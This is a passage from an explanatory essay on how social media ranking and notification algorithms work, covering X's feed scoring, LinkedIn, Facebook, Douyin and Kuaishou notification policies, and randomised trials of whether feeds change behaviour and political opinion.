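Dwell time has the smallest weight in the example, but it is the largest term in post A's score. Each second adds only 0.004, so it takes 125 seconds to equal a like that is certain to happen. But likes are never certain, and people look at almost everything for at least a moment. This data is invented, and the importance of dwell time on the real platform depends on how the model scales its estimates. X seems interested in relying on it more. In October, Elon Musk said that the company was developing models that better predict viewing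 time and whether people finish reading, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026). Mick also found a new term for finishing a video in the December formula, though its weight was still zero.

### Adjustments and filters

The full code would treat the cake and the complaint about nurses differently. Since August it has included a bonus of 15 on the weight for replies when the author and the viewer follow each other and the post is an original one, which makes the weight 20 instead of 5. If Ana and her cousin follow each other, the cake's score rises to 0.307. The software also multiplies the scores of posts from accounts that the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, which takes the stranger's post down to 0.205. The cake now wins without any cut to the basic weight for replies. (The 0.75 also applies to replies and reposts from accounts that Ana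 does follow, so only their original posts escape it.)

Another rule keeps one author from filling the feed. The first post by an author keeps its whole score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a minimum of 25%. If the stranger had another post ranked above the one about nurses, the nurses post's score would fall again, from 0.205 to 0.128, which is below the 0.157 that the cake post scores without the bonus.

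X went further in November, adding labels for posts that seem to push people into replying, sharing or clicking. Since early December, its software has checked for these labels while building the feed. According to X, predicted replies no longer count towards the score of a post with the reply label. Without its reply term, the post about nurses would have scored 0.023 in the original example, too low to outrank the post about the cake. Mick thinks the rule is probably live but could not confirm it, because X hasn't published the last switch in the chain.

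Some adjustments rank a post higher than its score would. In August, the software could lift one recent post at a time to around fifteenth or sixteenth place if its author had fewer than 1,000 followers and fewer than 1,000 people had seen it. By December, Mick reports, the limit was 50,000 followers, and the lift applied only to viewers who read the post's language. Without such a rule, a new author might never get the first few responses from which Phoenix could learn who likes their posts. Another step then moves similar posts apart, which lowers the total score somewhat.

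The software selects 50 posts to fill 35 places, because a separate set of rules removes spam, violent images and other unwanted material at the last stage. X applies 26 additional checks to posts from accounts that the viewer doesn't follow, so a post that looks slightly like spam may reach only the author's followers. One filter, which exists only because of Brazilian electoral law, removes certain posts from recommendations during the country's 2026 elections. Finally, the software inserts advertisements, and may reorder the posts so that no advertisement appears next to something the advertiser would object to.

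The transformer supplies all the predictions that the feed adds up. But many rules are written by hand, and several of them are strong enough to reverse the order the predictions would have produced, at least when two posts are as close as these. This makes it hard to accept X's claim that the transformer "does all the heavy lifting".

Other large platforms share at least part of this design. Meta describes Facebook's Feed as a mix of "connected content" and posts from people the user may not know yet, which corresponds to X's two main sources. The video platform in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* also uses scoring weights. X is unusual mainly because outsiders can look up its weights.

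### What the profile contains

Ana's profile on X consists of several kinds of data that the software combines whenever she opens the feed. No file on X's servers describes her as a nurse who cooks. The most important data is her engagement history, and the lasting embedding sums up what the model has learned about her over a longer period. According to X's documentation, the profile also includes the accounts and topics she follows, the people who follow her back, her internet address, and a record of the posts she has already seen.

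Some of the profile is guesswork. *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, a blog post on the released code, describes a step in Phoenix that guesses the user's gender and attaches a confidence score to the guess. Ana's profile can therefore include a claim about her that she never made and may not know about, which is what the GDPR means by evaluating "personal aspects" of someone. The presence of this step doesn't show how much it affects the ranking.

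Ana sets other parts directly by choosing whom to follow and which words to mute, and the software filters out posts with muted words without using any prediction. The part of the claim about systems acting on profiles *instead of* addressing persons is therefore too strong as a description of X, though it fits the scoring stage much better. At that stage, even "not interested", which is about as close as Ana can get to giving her opinion of a post, is one more action for Phoenix to predict.

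The profile doesn't record what Ana is trying to do. She meant to stay for one minute and stayed for twenty-five, but the formula doesn't include her intention, and the extra twenty-four minutes count in favour of whatever held her attention. If she had decided to read less about work in the evenings, she could mute a few words or unfollow some colleagues, but she couldn't state that aim and have the software adjust the feed to match. Bookmarks might have been a rough substitute, since people often save posts to come back to, but according to Mick their weight is zero. X sometimes places a survey in the twelfth position of the feed, but its documentation doesn't list survey answers among the predictions.

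The record also leaves out people's reasons. Ana might reply to the post about nurses because she enjoys the argument, or because she is upset, and regret it an hour later. Both enter her history as a reply, and both make similar posts more likely to reach her. Phoenix might pick up the difference indirectly if people who reply in anger also tend to mute the author or close the app, but it would still be using their behaviour rather than their reasons. Dwell time is even harder to interpret, because thirty seconds on a post may mean that Ana was fascinated or that she had left her phone on the counter.

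The record also covers only what Ana does in the app. If she sharpens her knives that weekend on the knife video's advice, X gets no data on whether she was pleased with the result or cut herself unless she posts about it. Phoenix can become very accurate at predicting whether she will watch the next video without any information on whether the last one helped her.

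## How do platforms decide when to prompt a user?

A *notification policy* is a platform's rule for whether and when to prompt a user. X ranks posts for Ana only after she opens the app, so she decides when to look. With a notification, software sets the time, as it did when her phone buzzed while she was cooking. Notification policies are probably the clearest case of software scheduling what people do. Unlike a feed, which has to show something whenever a user opens it, a notification policy can send nothing and wait for a better time.

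Some prompts, such as direct messages, can't wait, but others can wait for days. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022) describes a queue that LinkedIn keeps for each user's less urgent notifications, such as news of a colleague's work anniversary. Every few hours, software either sends the top item in the queue or holds it back. The anniversary is the reason for the notification, but LinkedIn times it according to what it expects will bring the user back most often.

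### Why predicting clicks is not enough

The simplest policy sends a notification whenever the predicted chance that the user will open it exceeds a threshold. Twitter had a rule like this, with a separate threshold for each of six types of user. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Should I send this notification?*, explain why software can't find the right threshold by counting immediate opens. Nobody can open a notification that never arrives, so sending always looks better than not sending, however unlikely the user is to open it. The harm comes later, when people start ignoring the app's notifications or switch them off.

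A high predicted chance of a visit also doesn't mean that the prompt would cause it, just as the shop's reminder about winter coats changed nothing. LinkedIn's older policy allowed for this by estimating each user's chance of visiting soon with the notification and without it. It sent the notification if the relative increase was larger than a threshold, τ:

$$\frac{P(\text{visit}\mid\text{send}) - P(\text{visit}\mid\text{not send})}{P(\text{visit}\mid\text{not send})} > \tau$$

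Suppose Ana has a 60% chance of opening LinkedIn this afternoon without a prompt and 63% with one, while her brother has a 4% chance without and 5% with. The relative increase is 5% for Ana and 25% for her brother. If the threshold τ is 0.1, the software prompts only him, although a prompt would raise her chance by three percentage points and his by one. The rule therefore tends to leave frequent visitors alone, even when this loses some visits. It relies on a statistical model to estimate what each user would do with and without a prompt, and the model could be wrong about any of them.

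LinkedIn's staff had to find τ by testing values on live users, which typically took one to three weeks. Yuan and colleagues wanted a method that would learn from the data how to trade off visits now against visits later.

### Reinforcement learning and Facebook's rule

*Reinforcement learning* trains software to make a series of decisions by scoring the results. At each step, the software receives a description of the situation (the *state*), chooses an *action*, and gets a number (the *reward*). Training adjusts its choices to increase the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for a little less. In LinkedIn's version, the state includes a user's last visit and recent notifications, the action is to send a notification or not, and the reward is given for a visit before the next decision. If too many prompts today lead to fewer visits next week, the software can learn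 to hold some back. The reward is only used in training, and Ana doesn't receive it. Yuan and colleagues treat users as part of the "environment", which is what the software acts on.

Facebook was already using the method for push notifications when Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Horizon*, described its system. The state covers the person and the candidate notification, and the two actions are to send it or drop it. The reward counts interactions and activity on Facebook, minus a penalty for each notification sent. From past data, the software learns to estimate Q(send) and Q(drop), the total future reward to expect after each action. It sends the notification if

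$$\text{sigmoid}\big(Q(\text{send}) - Q(\text{drop})\big) \ge \text{threshold}, \qquad \text{sigmoid}(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The sigmoid function turns the difference between Q(send) and Q(drop) into a number between 0 and 1, and a difference of zero becomes 0.5. Suppose the threshold is 0.55. If Q(send) is 0.4 higher than Q(drop) for the comment on Ana's photo, the result is 0.599 and the software sends the notification. If Q(send) is only 0.1 higher for a post in a group she has joined, the result is 0.525 and the software drops the notification. Sending the second notification has a slightly higher expected reward than dropping it, but this threshold requires a difference of about 0.2.

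Facebook used a separate automatic controller to adjust the threshold so that the new policy sent roughly the same share of notifications as the old one. Any improvement should therefore have come mostly from better choices rather than more notifications. Gauci and colleagues report a significant increase in activity but give no percentage. The new policy performed about as well as the old one at first, then outperformed it as it retrained daily on the results of its own decisions.

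Learning from data doesn't guarantee a better policy. When Yuan and colleagues trained 128 versions in a simulation, only 38 earned more reward than the policy that produced the training data.

### LinkedIn's 2025 system

LinkedIn later replaced its learned policy with another, which Ocejo, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers*. Notifications are created throughout the day, and the software processes them in batches at regular intervals. One user may have hundreds of candidates. A ranking model scores them and passes only the top one to the policy, which decides what to do with it.

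The state includes how many notifications of each type the user has received in recent hours, how long ago they last visited, how often they usually visit, details from their profile, and what the candidate notification is about. The policy can then send a push notification to the phone's screen, update only the badge on the app's icon, or do nothing. If Ana had already received two pushes that morning, the policy might update only the badge for a colleague's anniversary.

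LinkedIn's policy is trained on three kinds of reward. The first is the predicted chance of a click, which comes from models LinkedIn already used for ranking. The second is an actual visit before the next decision. The third is a penalty for volume, meant to limit fatigue. Using predicted clicks makes training less noisy, but any error in those predictions carries over into the policy.

The policy is a transformer trained on a week of records from a random 2% of users. For these users, the older policy had made some of its choices at random, so that the records would include decisions it wouldn't normally make. The transformer learned which actions went with which later rewards. In use, it estimates the range of future rewards that is realistic for a user, sets a target around the 70th percentile of that range, and selects the action that best fits the target. Staff can adjust the target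 for each reward separately. When they raised the target for clicks in a series of live tests, the click rate rose.

In one-week tests, each on 2% of users, the new policy increased sessions (separate visits) by 0.72% over the previous learned policy and sent 1.68% fewer notifications. The click rate didn't change significantly. The new policy had far more information about each user, because the older method became unstable when engineers added more. Some of the gain may therefore have come from a fuller profile rather than a better way of deciding, and the tests can't separate the two.

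### Douyin, Kuaishou and prompts written by language models

Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, has automated more of the timing. *A Self-Triggered Agentic Push Recommendation System* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that also sets when to consider the same user again, up to 24 hours later. The policy receives a positive reward for getting a person to open the app that day, and no further positive reward once they have. In the evening, it becomes more likely to prompt habitual users who haven't yet opened the app, and less likely to prompt people who rarely open it, because they probably won't open it anyway.

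This policy controls only some of the timing. Events such as a followed creator going live can also trigger a decision, and fixed rules block new prompts for some minutes after a push or a visit. In a 14-day test, the number of days people used Douyin rose by 0.28%, and 1.9% fewer users withdrew permission for notifications. One part of the system reduced the share of users receiving more than 30 pushes a day by 9.3%, so some people still get more than 30 a day from one app.

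Kuaishou, a rival video app, has published more about how it chooses what to send than about how it decides when to send it. *HGenPush* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses a video to push using a person's viewing history, the notifications they have received and clicked, and details such as age and gender. The first version increased daily active users by 0.126%. The increase rose to 0.181% after the team added a part that picks creators and a second round of training on what people do after a click, which was meant to reduce clickbait. The scoring rules for that second round are written by hand, and they give a video two points if someone watches it properly and take away ten if they report it.

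Language models now write some notifications too. In an early test, *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (2024) compared notifications that showed only a post's opening words with short summaries by a GPT model. At Kuaishou, staff could write only a few thousand notifications a day, while the platform received hundreds of millions of uploads. In *PushGen* (2025), Bie, Cao and colleagues trained a language model to write several notifications for each video in set styles, such as suspense, emotion or practical advice. A second model predicts which of two versions will get more clicks, and is right about 74% of the time. The wording is fitted to the video, so a user's profile would affect which video they hear about but not how the notification describes it.

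The new texts got 14% more clicks than the machine-written ones they replaced, but daily active users rose by only 0.067%. Presumably most of the extra clicks came from people who would have used Kuaishou that day anyway. Bie and colleagues decided not to train the writing model directly on predicted clicks. Celebrities' names and specific numbers attract clicks, so the model might have learned to add them even when they weren't in the video.

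### What gains of less than 1% measure

The companies' main results look similar, although they use different measures:

| Source | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues (Twitter) | Hand-tuned thresholds | +0.20% daily users, 5.8% fewer notifications |
| Yuan and colleagues (LinkedIn) | Relative-increase rule | +0.30% sessions, 3.5% fewer notifications |
| Ocejo and colleagues (LinkedIn) | Earlier learned policy | +0.72% sessions, 1.7% fewer notifications |
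| Liang and colleagues (Kuaishou, first version) | Existing recommender | +0.126% daily users |
| Zhang and colleagues (Douyin) | Times planned before the day began | +0.28% active days |

These randomised tests are good evidence of influence. But, as with Netflix's test of a frozen recommender, each figure measures only the gain over a system that engineers had already optimised, not the total effect of notifications.

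Such a figure is also a poor guide to any one person's behaviour. Suppose 1,000 people each open LinkedIn ten times a week, making 10,000 sessions. A gain of 0.72% adds 72 sessions. That could mean one extra session per person about every fourteen weeks, or one extra session each for 72 people that week and no change for the other 928. For the company, a small percentage can still be a large number of people. Kuaishou has over 400 million daily users, so a gain of 0.126% is about 500,000 more people a day.

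Twitter's 33-day experiment best shows what additional prompts achieve. When O'Brien and colleagues removed the threshold, and in some groups also raised the daily limit, people received 17% to 25% more notifications. Daily users rose by only 0.4% to 0.5%, and the share of notifications that people opened fell by 12% to 16%. Two of the learned policies cut notifications by about 13%, and daily users fell by 0.2% to 0.3%. At least on Twitter, the least promising notifications had very little effect on whether people came back. The most promising ones may well have had a larger effect, but the experiment didn't remove them.

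### Trials of switching notifications off

Independent researchers have tested larger changes on far fewer people. In *Beyond the Buzz* (2025), a preregistered randomised trial with 205 participants, disabling notifications for a week had no detectable effect on how often people checked their phones or how long they used them, according to phone logs. Participants also did not feel more productive or less distracted. They felt that checking their phones had become less habitual, but they were more afraid of missing out.

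This counts against the view that notifications drive most phone use. It doesn't contradict the companies' results, since a trial with 205 people could easily miss a change of less than 1%. The outcomes also differ. A LinkedIn prompt might bring Ana to LinkedIn instead of another app, which would increase LinkedIn's sessions without adding to her screen time. A week may also be too short for a habit to fade if years of notifications helped to form it.

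Delivering notifications in batches may be more useful than switching them off. Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019), in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, randomly assigned 237 smartphone owners in India to receive notifications as usual, every hour, three times a day or not at all for two weeks. Compared with those who received them as usual, the three-times-a-day group felt more attentive, less stressed and more in control of their phones. People who got no notifications had few of these benefits and felt more anxious. The results rest mostly on what people said about their own feelings, and the researchers excluded 108 others who had answered too few surveys, which weakens the evidence. The abstract also lists both higher and lower productivity among the effects of batching.

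Prompts can also distract people without changing which app they open. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research reveals the cognitive cost of smartphone notifications*, reports on a study in which a single notification disrupted concentration for about seven seconds. None of the rewards described above accounts for that disruption unless the user reacts in a way that the platform records.

### Skinner's pigeons

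Critics often compare notifications to B. F. Skinner's experiments, in which a pigeon pecked at a disc and sometimes got food. The rule that links pecks to food is a *schedule of reinforcement*. On a fixed-ratio schedule, food comes after a set number of pecks, such as every tenth. On a variable-ratio schedule, the number changes unpredictably, much as it does with a slot machine. On an interval schedule, food comes for the first peck after a fixed or varying wait. Behaviour rewarded only some of the time tends to persist longer after the rewards stop than behaviour rewarded every time.

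Fitz and colleagues compare notifications to slot machines, but the research they cite is about variable intervals, which seem a better match. If Ana checks for comments twenty times in an hour, she won't get more than if she checks once, because her friends write when they feel like it. Swiping through videos is closer to playing a slot machine, because each swipe is another chance to find a good video, just as each pull of the lever is another chance to win.

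A notification's buzz comes before the user acts, so in Skinner's terms it is a cue rather than reinforcement, like a light that signals to a pigeon that food is available. The platform controls this cue, but the reinforcement is a friend's comment, which the user finds on opening the app.

Notification policies resemble Skinner's experiments in one important respect. He changed behaviour by arranging what the animal encountered and recording its responses, without asking it anything. Twitter users were more likely to open a notification if they had opened the last few, and less likely if they had ignored them. This could be conditioning, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that somebody who opens notifications only at weekends would produce the same pattern without having learned anything. They therefore built policies on the assumption that 20%, 40% or 60% of the pattern was causal. The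 20% version did best, though the versions also had different daily limits.

It is much less clear that platforms use unpredictable rewards to keep people hooked, at least through notifications. The published policies are rewarded in training for clicks and visits, and several are penalised for sending too many notifications, but none is rewarded for being unpredictable. Twitter's model treats an ignored notification as a loss that makes the next one less likely to work, whereas on the slot-machine theory an occasional disappointment should help to keep people checking. Software trained to increase visits could still learn an irregular schedule without anyone planning it, if irregular prompts worked better. The companies' papers don't test for this. Zhang and colleagues show that Douyin's new policy left longer gaps between notifications, but not whether the gaps became more or less regular.

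The batching trial is also inconclusive. Batching makes notifications more predictable but also reduces interruptions, and the abstract reports benefits only for the group that received batches three times a day, although hourly batches are just as predictable. *(Dis)engagement by design* (2026), a doctoral thesis based partly on field experiments, concludes that personalisation helps to sustain established social media habits but matters less while a habit is forming. This weakens the case that personalised rewards create the habit.

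A better test would give people the same number of prompts at fixed times in some weeks and at irregular times in others. Health researchers already use a similar design. In *Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns*, software randomly assigned each intern each week to get messages about mood, activity or sleep, or no messages. A platform that tried this with its own notifications should count how often people open the app without a prompt, because a habit of the kind Skinner described would show up there.

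## Do feed algorithms change what people do and believe?

Tests of notifications mostly measure visits, but critics of feeds worry that the choice and order of posts change what people believe as well as what they click on. Researchers have tested this mainly on American politics, and some of their results seem to contradict each other.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The X trial by Gauthier and colleagues is unusually informative because it tested the effects of turning the algorithmic feed both on and off. Of the 4,965 people who finished it, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one. About half of each group was randomly assigned to switch feeds for seven weeks in the summer of 2023, while the rest kept the feed they had.

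Among people who started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm scored 0.14 standard deviations higher on a combined measure of engagement than those who stayed. A shift of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 56th percentile. Of those who switched, 82% said they used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed.

Their opinions also changed. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to find the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. On an index of all the questions about policy and current news, they were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative, which is almost as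 large as the algorithm's effect on engagement. The estimates are not very precise. For example, the 4.7-point increase could plausibly be anything from 0.7 to 8.7 points.

Seven weeks of the algorithm seem to have changed what some people thought about that summer's news. Most of this shift came from Republicans and independents, though the sample was too small to compare the parties reliably. The algorithm had no detectable effect on which party people supported, or on *affective polarisation*, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. These estimates are precise enough to rule out all but small effects.

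Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Among people who started on the algorithmic feed, those who moved to the chronological one reported slightly less engagement than those who stayed, but the difference of 0.06 standard deviations could be due to chance. Their opinions hardly differed either. Three times as many people started on the algorithmic feed as on the chronological one, so the trial should easily have detected a shift of 0.12 standard deviations in the opposite direction.

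### How an effect could outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation lies in the accounts people follow. Several hundred participants ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from each feed. News organisations accounted for 27% of posts in the chronological feed but only 11% in the algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed had more posts from political activists (27%, compared with 22%) and entertainment accounts (52%, compared with 42%). The algorithm also promoted conservative posts more than liberal ones, and the average post it showed had nearly five times as many likes as the average post in the chronological feed.

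People who switched to this feed started to follow some of the accounts they found there. By the end, nearly 12% of them followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. If both groups then used the chronological feed, those who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm would see 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the other group.

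Suppose Ana follows 50 accounts on X that each post twice a day, so her chronological feed has 100 posts a day. The algorithm then shows her five activists who each post ten times a day, and she follows them. If she switches the algorithm off, her chronological feed has 150 posts a day, and a third of them come from activists she found through the algorithm.

This explanation fits the data, but the trial didn't test it directly, because no group switched the algorithm on and then off again. The evidence that people start following new accounts comes from only 556 users who started on the chronological feed and let the researchers see their accounts. The evidence that people keep following them comes from different users, who started on the algorithmic feed. After leaving it, they followed much the same kinds of accounts as those who stayed.

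People who had chosen the chronological feed before the trial were slightly older, better educated and more interested in hard news than those using the algorithmic feed. Adjusting for those differences didn't remove the contrast between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off. But people who seek out the chronological setting may also care more about control, and might react differently to the same posts. A cleaner test would assign people a feed on the day they join, or remove the accounts they followed while using the algorithm when it is switched off.

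X has also replaced its 2023 ranking system with the one built around Phoenix, so the old result can't show whether the new system favours the same kinds of accounts.

### The Meta study of the 2020 election

The best-known earlier test had a quite different result. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta during the 2020 US election and moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithmic feed to a chronological one.

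Guess and colleagues found that the users taken off the algorithmic feed spent substantially less time on both platforms and were less active there. Political posts and posts from untrustworthy sources became more common in these users' feeds on both platforms, while uncivil posts and posts with slurs became less common on Facebook.

Yet the study detected no effect on political attitudes or polarisation. In other experiments from the same collaboration, showing people fewer reshared posts or less content from those who agreed with them did not change their attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's interview with Guess, *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

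This is good evidence that feeds influence what people do. However, the chronological feed changed what people read during an election campaign and their views stayed about the same, which is evidence against the idea that feeds shape opinion from day to day.

### Can both results be right?

The Facebook and X findings would be consistent if the algorithm's effects last after it is switched off. Guess and colleagues tested only the effect of switching the algorithm off, and doing so on X also had no detectable effect on opinions. If people on Facebook had spent years following pages they found through the algorithm, a chronological feed would still show them many of those pages.

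Gauthier and colleagues find some support for this in experiments where people left Facebook altogether. One in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Another, during the 2020 election, seemed to reduce support for Trump, though the result missed the threshold its researchers had set in advance. These experiments are weak evidence about the algorithm itself, because people who left Facebook also lost the accounts they followed, friends' news, groups and advertisements.

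The two companies' algorithms may also have favoured different content. X's algorithm showed people more political posts than the chronological feed did, and conservative posts increased most. Meta's algorithm showed people less political content than its chronological feed did. Perhaps X's algorithm changed opinions because it had a consistent slant, and Meta's didn't because it had none. This would explain the difference between the platforms without assuming that an algorithm's effects last after it is switched off, but it wouldn't explain why switching off X's algorithm, which had the same slant, had no effect.

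Neither trial found an effect on affective polarisation. Their results differ only for opinions on policy and current events, and the events were different in each trial. An opinion about a new criminal investigation may be easier to change than one about a presidential candidate whom voters have watched for four years.

Persistence seems the best of these explanations, because it could account for the null results on both platforms and the researchers observed at least part of the mechanism. Only a trial on new Facebook users, who don't already follow accounts because of an earlier algorithm, could confirm that it explains the Meta result.

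### Moving hostile posts up or down

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed only the ranking of hostile political posts in X's feed. An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method. A browser extension sent participants' For You feeds to a server, where a language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile and made up about 11% of the average participant's feed.

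The trial ran in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 people completed it. The extension changed nothing for the first three days. For the next week, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added extra ones for another. Each group had its own control group with an unaltered feed.

On a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are only just distinguishable from zero, so the true effects could be much smaller. But the two experiments used different participants and moved feelings in opposite directions, as predicted, which makes a fluke less likely. Most participants said they hadn't noticed any effect of the extension, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

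Participants also reported their emotions in short surveys inside the feed. Anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 in the group that saw fewer hostile posts, and rose by about 5 in the group that saw more. These differences had disappeared by the final survey, but the changes in feelings about the other party remained. Piccardi and colleagues compare those changes to roughly three years of rising hostility between American parties. The arithmetic is fair, but the comparison may mislead, because the final survey took place the day after the trial and can't show whether the changes would last even a month.

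Neither of the feed-switching trials found an effect on affective polarisation. This experiment probably did because its intervention was stronger. The extension removed about 91% of hostile posts from people's view, a much more targeted change than replacing one ordinary feed with another. The result shows how a ranking could affect people's feelings, which is close to the idea behind performative power, but it doesn't show how X's own ranking affects them.

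The extension had this effect without using a profile of each user, at least when it moved posts down. It demoted the same kinds of posts for everyone, based on their text.

The evidence on behaviour is less clear. The 2024 version of the paper found no significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts, but the published version differs on engagement. The trial is therefore a poor guide to whether a less hostile feed would reduce activity on X.

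*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, reports on a larger and much longer test. Researchers randomly assigned 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X to a control group or one of five alternative rankings for six months during the 2024 presidential election. One ranking added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum, matched to topics in the person's feed. Another moved posts up if they seemed likely to bridge divisions, and down if they contained insults or moral outrage.

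On average, the five rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations, and the gap between people's feelings about the two parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Time on the platforms hardly changed, falling by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rising by 0.32 on X. The researchers found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

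The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team expects larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranking, because the extension didn't reach people's phones and writers would adapt their posts to the new rules. That is plausible, but the team also calls the effects of changing an algorithm "permanent, and potentially compounding", which goes well beyond the data. Six months of altered rankings changed people's feelings about as much as one week did in the study by Piccardi and colleagues. The comparison is rough because the rankings and measures differed, but it gives no sign of compounding.

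### Recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Many critics have feared that YouTube's recommendations draw viewers towards ever more extreme opinions. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested this in four experiments with 8,883 people. They built a copy of the site with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three experiments, people watched an opening video and then repeatedly chose the next from four recommendations, up to five videos in all. Some people got two recommendations each time that took the same side as the video they had just watched, and others got three.

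That one extra recommendation changed what people watched. With the slanted recommendations, the liberal share of the videos that liberals chose rose by 6 percentage points, and the liberal share of those that conservatives chose fell by 12. Random clicking would have produced a shift of about 12 points, so conservatives' choices shifted about as much as if they had clicked at random, and liberals' about half as much. People with strong views also chose their own side 4 to 5 points more often than chance would predict, whatever the recommendations.

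Slanted recommendations changed how long some groups watched. In one experiment, moderates who began with a liberal video watched for 7.3 minutes longer. In another, moderates who began with a conservative video watched for 4.9 minutes less. These differences are large, since the average session lasted 23 minutes.

Liu and colleagues found that opinions barely changed. They measured opinions on an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and nearly all the differences were too small to distinguish from zero. The two exceptions, both in the third experiment, were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05. If 16% of people moved one step on every five-point question, the index would shift by 0.04, and the experiments were large enough to detect effects of about that size. Liu and colleagues also found that the opening video had some effect on moderates' opinions, so the survey could detect persuasion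 when it occurred.

The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" more directly. People watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. The increase made no detectable difference to their opinions. YouTube's real recommendations may not become more extreme in this way. Liu and colleagues analysed transcripts and found that extreme videos led to slightly more moderate recommendations.

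A single session can't show what years of viewing might do, and an average could hide effects on a small group of susceptible people. But the session was not unusually short for this kind of test. Liu and colleagues reviewed ten years of comparable experiments in the journal *PNAS* and found that people typically saw the persuasive material for less than two minutes. A more serious limit for the claim about profiling is that the recommendations were based on the video a person had just watched, not on their viewing history. The experiments therefore tested the effect of a slanted supply of videos, but not what a profile would add.

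### The same posts in a different order

A feed can affect behaviour even if it shows everyone the same posts. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 people three screenshots each of Reddit's popular page. Each screenshot had ten posts, rotated so that the same post might be first for one person and eighth for another. People had two minutes per screenshot to choose one to three posts they wanted to read more about.

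People selected the first post on the page about 36% of the time and the ninth about 22% of the time. The odds that someone would select a post were roughly two-thirds higher if it was at the top than if it was in the lower half of the page, though odds exaggerate the difference a little. Matching a topic the person had said they liked raised the odds by 40%, and coming from a forum they often visited about doubled them.

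Hardly anyone thought a post's position had affected their choice. When Chan and colleagues asked people how they had chosen, 94% mentioned the posts' content and only 4.6% mentioned position. Position had no detectable effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made people judged a post to be.

Chan and colleagues interpret this as an implicit bias towards higher-ranked posts. A simpler possibility is that people probably read from the top and, since they could select only three posts, some may have stopped looking once they had found three they liked. They would then be right that they chose each post for its content, even though the order determined which posts they seriously considered. Similarly, Ana could truthfully say that she watched the knife video because she likes cooking.

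The experiment used still images and required everyone to select something, so the exact figures may not apply to a live feed. The effect could well be larger there, because people can stop scrolling before they reach the lower posts. As with the search results that Powermeter rearranged, the order influenced people even though it wasn't based on any information about them.

### Seeing more posts or sharing more of them

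Suppose someone shares more of a politician's posts after a change in their feed. They may have seen more of the posts, or they may have become more willing to share each one. Pisani and colleagues built their 2026 simulation of Italian Twitter to separate these two possibilities, which they call exposure and engagement. In simplified form:

$$\text{expected retweets} = \text{posts seen} \times P(\text{retweet} \mid \text{seen})$$

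How many posts a user sees from each politician or news outlet depends on how often that account posts and on what similar users have been retweeting. How likely the user is to retweet a post depends on how they responded to that account in the previous month.

Suppose Ana sees 40 posts by politician A and 10 by politician B in a month, and retweets 10% of each. She will retweet about four posts by A and one by B. If a chronological feed showed her 25 posts by each, she would retweet 2.5 of each on average, although she would be no more or less likely to retweet any given post. If she kept her original feed but a message about misinformation made her more careful, so that she retweeted only 8% of what she saw, she would retweet an average of 3.2 posts by A and 0.8 by B. She would share less overall, but four-fifths of her retweets would still be of A's posts.

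The simulations gave similar results. The chronological feed spread attention, reduced segregation and modestly reduced engagement. The researchers also simulated two interventions aimed at users: "prebunking", which teaches people about misinformation before they meet it, and prompts to think about accuracy. Both reduced engagement, slightly narrowed people's attention and left segregation about the same. In this model, changing what people see affects the overall debate more than changing how they respond. The trial by Guess and colleagues could not have detected a change in the overall debate, because it measured effects on individuals.

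The separation depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Pisani and colleagues had no record of what anyone saw, so they inferred it from earlier retweets. The model described each month better than repeating the previous month's retweets, except in March 2020, when Covid reached Italy. But it overestimated segregation, and it assumes that people only retweet accounts they retweeted the month before. This leaves out the discovery of new accounts, which is how Gauthier and colleagues think X's algorithm had a lasting effect.

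Still, the distinction helps explain the YouTube result. People's choices there changed about as much as the supply of videos did, or less, so changes in exposure can account for them without any change in taste or opinion.

### Conduct and belief

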